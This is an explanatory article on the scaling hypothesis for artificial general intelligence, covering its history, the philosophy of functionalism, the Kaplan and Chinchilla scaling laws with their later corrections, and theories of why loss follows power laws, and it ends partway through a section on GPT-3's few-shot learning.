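# The Scaling Hypothesis for Artificial General Intelligence and What It Assumes About Minds

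## What the scaling hypothesis claims and what it assumes about minds

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple learning algorithms will become generally intelligent if they get enough parameters, data and computing power. It concerns artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units whose connections change as the program learns from examples. If the hypothesis is right, the difference between a program that garbles its sentences and a machine with the mental range of a person is mostly size. Its opponents think that intelligence depends on particular mechanisms that people must discover and build, and that more computing power will not replace them.

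The scaling hypothesis is partly a claim about engineering and partly a claim about minds. Engineers have measured, with some care, that networks' prediction errors fall along a smooth curve as the networks grow. But anyone who moves from "this program predicts text very well" to "this program understands what it reads" relies on a view of what understanding is, and philosophers have argued about that view since the 1960s.

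### From hardware forecasts to a hypothesis

The idea predates the programs that made it famous. In the 1990s Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, noticed that AI programs improved at about the pace at which researchers got faster computers. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) illustrates this with computer vision, measuring computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). A computer running at 1 MIPS could track a white line on a mottled background, one at 10 MIPS could follow a patch of grey, and one at 100 MIPS could follow a road. To estimate the power needed to match a human brain, Moravec started from the retina, which makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer needs about 1,000 MIPS to do the retina's job.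 The brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS. He expected machines of that power to be cheap in the 2020s.

Moravec's arithmetic rests on the philosophical premise that whatever does the retina's job is as good as a retina. He counted the computing power an efficient program would need to imitate the overall function of groups of a thousand neurons. He thought this figure was probably too low for simulating the neurons themselves. Moravec (1998) claimed in *Power and Presence* that the growth of computing power sets the pace of progress, but he did not show that hardware would be enough.

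Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn from rewards), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over seventy years general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with programs that learned by playing themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. Each time, built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress levelled off, and a method based on search or learning overtook it once computers got cheaper. Sutton's explanation is that the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down, so researchers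 should build only the methods that can discover them.

This is good evidence for preferring methods that can use more computation, but much weaker evidence that any one of them leads to general intelligence, since people also had to invent each of the winning methods. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), adds that brute-force search fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess, even with more computing power, and that the large gains come from searching more efficiently.

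The hypothesis took its present form in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a program that continues any text a user gives it. GPT-3 had much the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but was 117 times larger. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, a skill that nobody had built in. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent writer Gwern Branwen took this as support for an old and unpopular idea among neural-network researchers that intelligence is "just" simple units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience on a very large scale. Branwen also argued that a network that predicts text well enough must come to understand what the text is about.

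### How a language model learns

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words, and punctuation marks. After "the kettle is on the", a good model gives a high probability to "stove" and almost none to "of".

Loss measures how well the model does this. Take the probability that the model gave to the token which actually came next, and take its negative logarithm to base 2. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs 1 bit, a token at one eighth costs 3 bits, and a token of which the model was certain costs nothing. The loss is the average over a long text of N tokens:

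loss = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(token | all earlier tokens)

A model's loss is its average surprise, and lower is better. Researchers also call it cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and they measure it in nats instead of bits when they use natural logarithms. Some measure it per character instead of per token. Branwen notes that a program that guesses characters blindly has a loss of 8 bits per character, and that learning only how often each letter and the space occur lowers the loss to about 5.

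Parameters are the numbers that set the strength of the connections in the network. They start out random. The network predicts the next token, the training algorithm calculates the loss and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered it, and the cycle repeats over an enormous body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is always the token that comes next. This stage is called pretraining and is traditionally the largest part of the work. Later stages turn the network into an assistant that follows instructions. Researchers measure the loss on text they kept out of training to check whether the network has only memorised its training material.

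Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and its pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ operations.

### The weak version and the strong version

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish two versions of the scaling hypothesis, one describing what researchers measured and the other what they hoped for. The weak scaling hypothesis, which does not mention intelligence, is that loss falls as a power law of compute, so every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion. The strong scaling hypothesis adds that new cognitive abilities appear as the loss falls, and its supporters expect these eventually to include general intelligence.

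Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find the weak version easy to test but not very interesting on its own. The strong version matters more, but they hold that no result could refute it as it stands, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If a larger model lacks some ability, a believer can always wait for the next one. This complaint fits the 2020 hypothesis well, since Branwen asked what future models would learn and answered "I don't know." But part of the problem comes from Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's own definition, which requires the abilities to be unpredictable. Someone who expects abilities to improve steadily as the loss falls can drop that requirement, name the tests in advance, and hold a strong hypothesis that evidence could refute.

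Branwen uses the word "weak" differently from Rushing and Gomez-Lavin. In the 2020 essay, the "weak scaling hypothesis" is the view, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind from outside, that researchers must find the right algorithms one at a time, in effect rebuilding a mammalian brain module by module, and that each module will then improve with scale. That is a complete plan for building a general intelligence, and a more ambitious claim than that loss falls with scale. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's usage is more helpful because it separates out the part of the hypothesis that rests on measurement.

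### What "general intelligence" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions. Language models largely drafted this report from the research organisation RAND, and human researchers checked it. One definition requires a system to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another requires it to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A third uses ten cognitive domains from the psychology of human intelligence to score machines against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% on this measure and GPT-5 scored 57%.

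Genewein and colleagues use a plainer standard for AGI, roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks, which is precise enough for most of the scaling debate. They point out that the first system to meet it will already be superhuman at many things, as current models are. A formal measure, the Legg–Hutter score, underlies their standard. It averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight.

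All of these definitions concern what a system does or what effects it has, so meeting them would not settle whether a machine understands anything.

### Minds as organisation

People who infer understanding from performance usually rely on functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines it as the doctrine that what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain is its role in the system it belongs to, regardless of its internal constitution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) makes a comparison with a mousetrap, which is anything that traps or kills mice, whether with a spring or with glue. On a simple functionalist account, pain is the state that injury tends to cause and that tends to cause the belief that something is wrong with the body, a wish for the pain to stop, anxiety and wincing.

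Most of that role lies inside the system, which is how functionalism differs from behaviourism, the older view that mental states are dispositions to behave. Behaviourists have trouble explaining how an actor can wince on cue without pain, or how a stoic can sit still in agony. A functionalist can explain both cases by saying that the stoic has inner states that the actor lacks.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the view an early, exact form in *The nature of mental states* (1975). He proposed, as an empirical hypothesis, that an organism that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton. Such a system has a set of internal states and a table that gives, for each combination of state and sensory input, the probability of every next state and every movement. Putnam called this table the system's functional organisation and held that to be capable of pain is to have a table of the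 right kind.

Because a table of this sort describes a computation, Putnam's proposal is a case of computational functionalism, the narrower view that the roles which matter are computational. For example, a drinks machine that charges two coins has two states, "waiting" and "one coin in". A coin that arrives in the waiting state moves the machine to "one coin in" and produces nothing. The next coin produces a drink and returns the machine to waiting. Being in the state "one coin in" amounts to having that place in the table. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report on machine consciousness, describes computational functionalism as popular among computer scientists but far from universally accepted. A functionalist can think that some of the important roles, such as keeping a body alive, are not computations.

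Putnam's main argument was that mental states are multiply realizable, meaning that physically different systems can be in the same kind of mental state. The theory that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain requires mammals, reptiles and octopuses to share that state whenever they are in pain, and no creature incapable of pain could ever be in it. The same must hold for every other mental state, so the theory fails if a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry while their brains are in chemically different states. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that they can.

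Substrate independence is the stronger thesis that a mind can run on any material that supports the right organisation, just as a game of chess is the same game on a wooden board, on a screen or by post. Octopuses do not establish this, since they too have neurons, and some biologists and philosophers think that living tissue does something chips cannot. Genewein and colleagues list substrate independence among the advantages of AI, but they mean that the same program can run on any sufficiently powerful digital computer. That is undisputed, but it is little evidence that a mind could be moved from neurons to silicon.

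The debate also relies heavily on the distinction between syntax, which is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics, which is what the symbols mean. A clerk who knows no Hungarian can correctly alphabetize a list of Hungarian words using syntax alone. The philosopher John Searle argued that computers only ever handle symbols in this way.

### Five assumptions

Getting from a falling loss to a machine that understands takes five assumptions, and a person can accept some of them and reject others.

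The weak version of the scaling hypothesis assumes only regularity, meaning that loss will keep falling predictably as parameters, data and compute increase.

Modelling is the assumption that good prediction requires a world model, an internal representation of the situation that produced the text. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call a similar assumption the compression hypothesis. A network that does well on unfamiliar text cannot have stored the answers, so it must hold some compact summary of the patterns in its training data. Researchers then infer that the most compact summary is something like a simulation of the world. That last step is the doubtful one, because some of the many patterns in text may be patterns of text only.

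Organisation is the claim that whatever has the right functional organisation understands, which is functionalism applied to understanding. Substrate is the further claim that computer chips can have this organisation as well as neurons can. Someone might accept Organisation but reject Substrate because they think the required organisation is so fine-grained, or so dependent on a living body, that only tissue could have it.

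Generality is the assumption that broad training data produce broad ability, which extends to tasks unlike anything in the data.

The strong version is ambiguous, because "cognitive abilities" may mean useful performance or may mean understanding. The assumptions it needs depend on which.

| Claim about scaled-up models | Regularity | Modelling | Generality | Organisation | Substrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
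| Their loss falls predictably | needed | no | no | no | no |
| They can do most human cognitive work | needed | helps | needed | no | no |
| They understand as generally as people do | needed | needed | needed | needed | needed |
| They are conscious as well | needed | needed | needed | needed, for experience too | needed, for experience too |

If the scaling hypothesis is a claim only about useful ability, it does not require a theory of what minds are. An airline can judge an autopilot by whether it avoids mountains, without deciding whether it knows what a mountain is. World models would help explain why ability carries over to new cases, but the claim would still hold if some other mechanism produced the same result.

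Attributing consciousness to a machine requires more than attributing understanding to it, since a person could accept that understanding is a matter of organisation but deny that experience, such as the feeling of pain, is too. Chandaria and colleagues arrange theories of consciousness on five levels of description, from outward behaviour through computation down to the living organism and its environment. The theories differ on which level is critical. In the paper's illustrative calculations, the probability that current language models have a capacity for consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8. Chandaria and colleagues warn that this range reflects sensitivity to assumptions and is not an empirical estimate. They also hold that consciousness and intelligence can in principle occur separately, so the scaling hypothesis could be true of intelligence without being true of consciousness.

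### The dispute over whether scale is enough

Forecasters argue mostly about useful ability. Sarma and colleagues say the central disagreement, which they call the "capability crux," is whether existing neural-network designs will reach AGI with more compute and data or whether AGI will require fundamentally new approaches. The experts they call "scaling maximalists" expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think current methods are a foundation but need new ideas, and their forecasts range from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" mainly doubt that the economy will change quickly, whatever the machines can do.

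Optimists argue that the scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude, that nobody has a principled reason why they should fail at any particular size, and that the resulting models are competent across a wide range of fields. Critics dispute different assumptions behind this case. By one estimate, language models will use up the stock of good public human text between 2026 and 2032, which could undermine the assumption of regularity unless artificial data can fill the gap. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, rejects the assumption of modelling, and with it generality, because he says text predictors lack world models, contact with the senses and the capacity to plan. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues call such systems "stochastic parrots", which produce fluent language without comprehension. Even if they are right, the optimists could still be right that these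 systems can do useful work.

Sarma and colleagues think a further fall in the loss would settle little, because both camps expect benchmark scores to keep rising and it is unclear how loss relates to general intelligence. They would look instead at whether training runs of $10 billion or more produce models that can handle unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long chains of steps.

Some evidence of that kind has arrived since. According to Genewein and colleagues, OpenAI's systems constructed a proof in 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that when an outside force acts on the fluid, a solution can "blow up", or become infinite, in a finite time. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such systems only recombine what they have read, but it is less clear what it proves about scale alone. Mathematics is a favourable field because a computer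 can check every step. Training has also changed, and its later stages, which use artificial tasks and rewards, have begun to match or overtake pretraining in their use of compute.

Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe will not reach human-level AGI. Systems built with it still cannot, among other things, keep learning after training or make robust decisions in changing surroundings. However, Genewein and colleagues class the remedies being studied as evolutions of the current approach. If so, scaling alone is not enough, but the scaling programme may still succeed.

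### Right outputs and the right organisation

The scaling hypothesis leaves open whether such a machine would understand. Training selects for the right outputs, because the loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives to the next token. Two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss, however much they differ inside. But according to functionalism, understanding depends on how a system is organised internally.

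Two pupils can get full marks in a multiplication test, one because she can multiply and the other because he has memorised the answer sheet. Identical marks can therefore come from different internal organisation. A question that isn't on the sheet would expose the second pupil, and Branwen makes a corresponding point about networks when he argues that the internet contains far too many sums for any network to memorise. This rules out memorisation, the crudest alternative to understanding, but it doesn't show that whatever networks do instead resembles what goes on in a person who understands.

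Putnam wrote that when two systems behave alike, this is "at least a reason to suspect" that they have similar functional organisation, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. His examples were animals, though, and an octopus that behaves like a hungry mammal has not been trained to do so. A language model resembles a human writer because it was trained to match human writing. Since training already explains the resemblance, it is weaker evidence of shared organisation than it would be in an octopus. It is still some evidence, since the easiest way to match the products of thought might be to reproduce part of its structure.

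Functionalists must also explain how similar the organisation has to be. Putnam allowed that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description, so having a functional organisation is trivial, and he was vague about which kind matters. Seol (2026), an independent researcher, takes a strict view in *The Giant Hippocampus*. The cortex is a mosaic of differently built regions, whereas the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and most of its successors, repeats one kind of block throughout. Seol concludes that making the Transformer larger cannot supply the missing structure. This goes too far, because identical blocks can come to do different things in training, and anyone who accepts multiple realizability has no reason to insist on the anatomy of a cortex.

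Seol is more persuasive on how hard it is to work out a mechanism's organisation by examining it, even when every part is visible. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of their field to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers with about 3,510 transistors and fully known wiring. They ran three video games on it and disabled transistors to see what stopped. Disabling some transistors stopped one game but not another, which made it look as if those transistors were specific to a game such as *Donkey Kong*. They actually did general work that only one of the games used, and none of the methods identified the chip's real functional parts. GPT-3 has about fifty million times as many parameters as the chip has transistors. A search inside a network has better prospects where researchers know beforehand exactly what a world model would have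 to contain and can check for only that.

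## The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

The evidence that loss falls predictably comes from experiments in which researchers train a family of networks that differ in size or amount of training data, then plot each network's loss and fit a curve through the points. The Chinese company Baidu did this across several fields in 2017, and OpenAI did it for language models in 2020. DeepMind ran similar experiments in 2022 and disagreed with OpenAI about how to allocate a fixed amount of computation.

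### Fitting the curves

For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained networks to translate, model language, classify images and recognise speech. They cut each training set into portions of increasing size, searched for the network that did best on each portion, and measured its error on held-out data. Their largest network had 193 million parameters, and the project used about fifty years of processor time.

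In every field the error fell as a power law, meaning in proportion to the amount of data raised to a fixed negative power. On a graph with logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line, and the exponent sets its slope. For models that predict words the exponent was about 0.066, so halving the loss would take roughly 40,000 times as much text. Existing theory mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, which would have allowed the same improvement with far less data. Better network designs lowered the line without making it steeper, and two different designs for word prediction had almost the same slope. The power law didn't hold for very small datasets, and with fewer than about 25 pictures per category the image networks did no better than guessing. Hestness and colleagues also expected a floor of error that no amount of data would remove, but they didn't reach it on any real task.

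Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found a separate law for each resource when the other resources were plentiful:

- loss ∝ N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters
- loss ∝ D^(−0.095), where D is the number of training tokens
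- loss ∝ C^(−0.050), where C is the compute, spent as efficiently as possible

Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The gains are small, but the trend in compute held over eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. The loss on books and Wikipedia fell along with the loss on the web pages, though it stayed higher by a roughly constant amount. This is only mild support for the assumption of generality, since all of the text was ordinary prose.

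### How to divide the compute

Training a model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a laboratory with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on less text or a small one on more. According to Kaplan and colleagues, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Laboratories followed this advice. GPT-3 and DeepMind's larger Gopher (280 billion parameters) both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

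Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that the large language models of the time were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In the most direct of their three analyses, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets. At each budget, the loss had a clear minimum at an intermediate size, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones could not be trained on enough tokens. As the budget grew, the best number of parameters and the best number of tokens grew at nearly the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should grow about 3.2 times. The resulting rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

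To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size (70 billion parameters), on more than four times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla beat Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests.

Part of the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step shifts the parameters. Engineers lower it during a run, and the schedule works best when it ends with the run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, so the loss they measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been in a run planned to stop there. This made training on small amounts of text look less effective than it was and distorted the trend they estimated. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues found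 that the best model size grows more slowly at large compute budgets than at small ones.

Later work found that the two groups' results also differed because they counted parameters differently. Every language model has an embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their parameter count, N. For one of their small models, with 2 layers and a width of 128, their formula gives about 0.4 million parameters, but the table holds another 6.4 million. For a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the table adds only 5%. Leaving it out makes the small models look much smaller than they are, so model size appears to grow faster with compute. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reproduced the disagreement in two-layer Transformers by counting parameters with and without the embedding table.

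Both groups found smooth curves but gave laboratories very different advice, so a smooth fit doesn't guarantee that the slope is right.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a single formula to all their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The loss L is in nats per token.

The term A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, and it shrinks as parameters are added. B/D^β is the loss due to training on only a sample of the text that people write, for a limited number of steps. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text.

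For Chinchilla, the size term is 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34, or about 0.083, and the data term is 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28, or about 0.163. Adding E gives a loss of about 1.94. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which takes about a hundred times the compute, lowers the loss to 1.81. The table shows the same calculation with the constants that *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted.

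| | Published constants: Chinchilla | Published constants: ten times both | Corrected constants: Chinchilla | Corrected constants: ten times both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Size term | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Loss | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

A loss of 1.94 nats is the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. At 1.81 the choice is among about six.

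The formula also corrects the simple version of the weak scaling hypothesis, in which every tenfold increase in compute cuts the whole loss by the same proportion. E is constant, so only the part of the loss above E falls as a power law. This is one reason the exponents here are so much larger than those of Kaplan and colleagues, whose laws have no E. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out E can make an estimated exponent less than half its proper value.

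### What the floor measures

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, which is the randomness left after a predictor has used everything the earlier tokens reveal. "My sister was born in" could continue with a month, a year or a town, and no predictor, however intelligent, can tell which from those words alone. At 1.69 nats, even an ideal predictor would on average be as unsure as someone choosing among five or six equally likely tokens.

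E depends only on the text and on how it is cut into tokens. It would be the same for a person, a Transformer, or an impossibly large table that listed the correct probabilities after every possible passage. A model's distance from E therefore does not show how the model works or how far it is from full understanding.

A model can be close to the loss floor and still have much to learn, because the loss is an average over all tokens, and a token that decides whether a proof is correct counts no more than a comma. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that even a small reduction in loss might bring a large improvement in quality. How well loss predicts ability is a separate empirical question, and OpenAI later published figures on it.

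### Errors in the fit

Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they recovered data for 240 of the training runs from a published chart by reading each point's position and colour. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied a ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. The stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

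The causes were two ordinary mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. Their fitting program also stopped too early because they averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which one of the lead researchers confirmed. The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two analyses, so the paper's practical advice still holds.

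The estimate of the floor, E, held up less well. It moved from 1.69 to 1.82, a change as large as the whole improvement that the published formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) also found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper are ambiguous by up to 15%. The 20-to-1 rule holds whichever count one uses, but when they deliberately added a constant to every count, or subtracted one, the estimate of E ranged from 1.57 to 1.90. Nobody has measured the entropy of text this way to better than about a tenth of a nat, and any claim to know how close current models are to the floor relies on a number that depends on the details of the fit.

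Researchers also have to choose the form of the equation. Barkeshli and colleagues think the Chinchilla formula has little theoretical support, and they predicted losses more accurately by training a small neural network on the measurements. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed earlier studies and concluded that the equation, the training setup and the fitting method can each change the resulting law.

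### How far the laws reach

Kaplan and colleagues predicted that their own scaling laws would eventually fail. They advised increasing the training text more slowly than the model size, and at some point the compute law predicts a lower loss than that much text can support. They estimated that this conflict would occur at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, though the parameter and token counts could be off by a factor of ten. They guessed that a model at that point would have extracted all the reliable information in natural language. But the conflict results largely from their advice. If the text grows as fast as the model, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, the losses predicted from compute and from text fall at almost the same rate, and the conflict occurs only at a much larger scale.

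Text then becomes the scarce resource. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, and the Chinchilla formula assumes that none of them repeat. With the published constants, an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of 1.85. More parameters cannot make up for missing text, so the forecast shortage of good public text could keep loss from continuing to fall along the curve. The laws don't show whether artificial text would work as well, because they were fitted to text that people wrote.

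Laboratories no longer treat the 20-to-1 rule as a target. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use will often train a smaller model on far more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

The laws also describe only well-run training. In theoretical work, the loss at a given size is the lowest that any choice of settings can achieve, and engineers have to find those settings. Hestness and colleagues saw the loss of their larger language models drift above the trend line, and brought it most of the way back by adjusting the learning rate and the number of examples per step. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a post based on practical experience training models, likewise warns that bigger models do not improve as automatically as people now assume. This makes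 the weak hypothesis a little harder to refute than it looks, since someone can always blame a disappointing run on its settings.

Even so, extrapolation from the scaling laws has a respectable record. Chinchilla was more than four times larger than any model in the fit, and it beat Gopher as predicted. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) argues that the laws carry over between generations of technology because compute in them means the work that the model's calculations require, however efficiently a machine does it. Better chips and software then make the next step along the curve cheaper without changing the curve. Nobody has a principled way to tell where the curve will end, which would require knowing why it exists.

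### Why a power law?

Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory behind their laws. Several theories have appeared since, and they differ on what a network gains as it grows.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed a geometric answer in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. They assumed that each piece of data is a point on a smooth surface with d dimensions, and that the network divides this surface into small patches and makes a straight-line approximation on each. Halving the width of the patches takes 2^d times as many parameters and cuts the loss by a factor of 16, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d), where N is the number of parameters. The prediction worked well for artificial tasks in which they controlled d. It did poorly for language models, where the measured exponent implies about 53 dimensions but they found at least 90. If the theory is right,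 a bigger model interpolates more finely between examples. This requires no understanding, but the theory doesn't exclude understanding either, since the dimensions of the surface might correspond to meaningful facts.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents the theory most favorable to the strong scaling hypothesis. It assumes that knowledge comes in separate chunks, called quanta, such as a fact or a method of adding numbers, and that networks learn the most frequently useful chunks first. If the chunk ranked k is useful with a probability proportional to k^(−(α+1)), then a network that has learned the first n chunks has a loss above the floor proportional to n^(−α). If each chunk takes up the same number of parameters, this loss falls as N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters.

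Michaud and colleagues built a test case from 500 small puzzles, some much more common than others, in which a network must determine whether the sum of three particular bits is odd or even. Networks learned to solve each puzzle quite suddenly, but the average loss over all the puzzles fell smoothly. This would explain how loss could be predictable even when abilities are not, which was Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's complaint about the strong hypothesis. In real language models, the loss on a few tokens drops abruptly at one model size, but on most tokens it improves at several sizes, so Michaud and colleagues have to assume that many chunks contribute to each prediction. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, derived the power-law spread of chunks that they had assumed, but his model suggests that networks learn many chunks gradually in parallel. *Physics of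 Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training time.

On this account, models acquire new skills as they get larger, and rare skills come last. Whether any of these skills amounts to understanding depends on what the skill is, and the mathematics is the same for a grasp of physics as for the habit of closing a bracket.

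Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, attributed the power law to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A language model must represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, as directions in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. The directions can't all be at right angles, so they overlap and interfere with each other. For a large number of well-spread directions in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is about 1/m, so the loss from interference halves when the width of the network doubles. This result holds for a wide range of word frequencies, an advantage over theories that require the data to have a particular form. In four families of public models, the loss above the floor was proportional to the width to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1.

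In this theory, a larger network may represent the same features as a smaller one, only with less noise. The explanation doesn't depend on what those features are or on whether the network understands anything. The theory covers the width of networks but not the amount of data. Liu's later summary, *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, attributes the benefit of extra layers mainly to averaging out errors, which also gives depth a modest role.

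Other researchers have started from the statistics of language. An attempt in 2025 by Łukasz Dębowski derived a power law from word frequencies, but in a highly simplified model of text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and predicted the exponent for data without fitting it to any curve of loss against data. They needed two measurements. One is β, the rate at which the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. The other is γ, the rate at which the next token becomes less uncertain as a predictor sees more of the preceding text. (This β is unrelated to the one in the Chinchilla formula.)

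In a sample of D tokens, chance produces spurious correlations of about 1/√D. Real correlations between tokens n apart have a strength of about n^(−β), so a model can detect and use them only out to a distance of about D^(1/(2β)). Since the loss above the floor falls as n^(−γ) when the model can use n tokens of context, it falls as D^(−γ/(2β)) as the sample grows. For a collection of simple children's stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, which predicts an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions agree, within the margins of error, with the losses of models that Cagnetta and colleagues trained.

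This is the most exact of the theories, but γ was estimated from the losses of trained models, because nobody can count every long passage directly. The tests also covered contexts of only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models use 100,000 or more. Within the tested range, training on ten times as many stories let a model use context nearly four times as long. Using a whole chapter to predict its last word might well require some grasp of the plot. Over a few sentences, though, grammar and common phrases could account for much of the gain, and the derivation involves only correlations.

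Barkeshli and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a power law does not require understanding. They joined about 8,000 points at random with some 50,000 lines and gave each point its own token. They then trained two-layer Transformers on random walks along these lines to predict the next point from the path so far. The loss fell as a power law in both parameters and data, and the fits were nearly as good as those for natural language. Neither the network of points nor the walks contained any power law, and the only thing to understand was which points were neighbours.

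The straight line on the graph is therefore not evidence for the assumption of modelling, since it appears even when the data have no meaning. It isn't evidence against the assumption either, because a Transformer that has learned every point's neighbours has captured all of the small world that produced its data, and a language model might have to do something similar with a much larger world.

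## GPT-3 and the argument that good prediction requires understanding

In May 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, which led people to connect a falling loss with intelligence. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token of web pages, books and Wikipedia articles, but it could also translate, do sums, answer trivia questions and unscramble words. GPT-3 prompted Branwen to argue that good prediction requires understanding. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, later made a similar argument. Their argument is the main support for the assumption of modelling.

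### New tasks from a few examples

Before GPT-3, engineers usually adapted a language model to each new task by fine-tuning it (training it further on thousands of labelled examples). In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether a large enough model could do without this. They trained eight models, from 125 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion, and then kept the parameters fixed. To set a task, they put some solved examples in the prompt (the text that the model continues), followed by an unsolved one. The prompt usually had room for between 10 and 100 examples.

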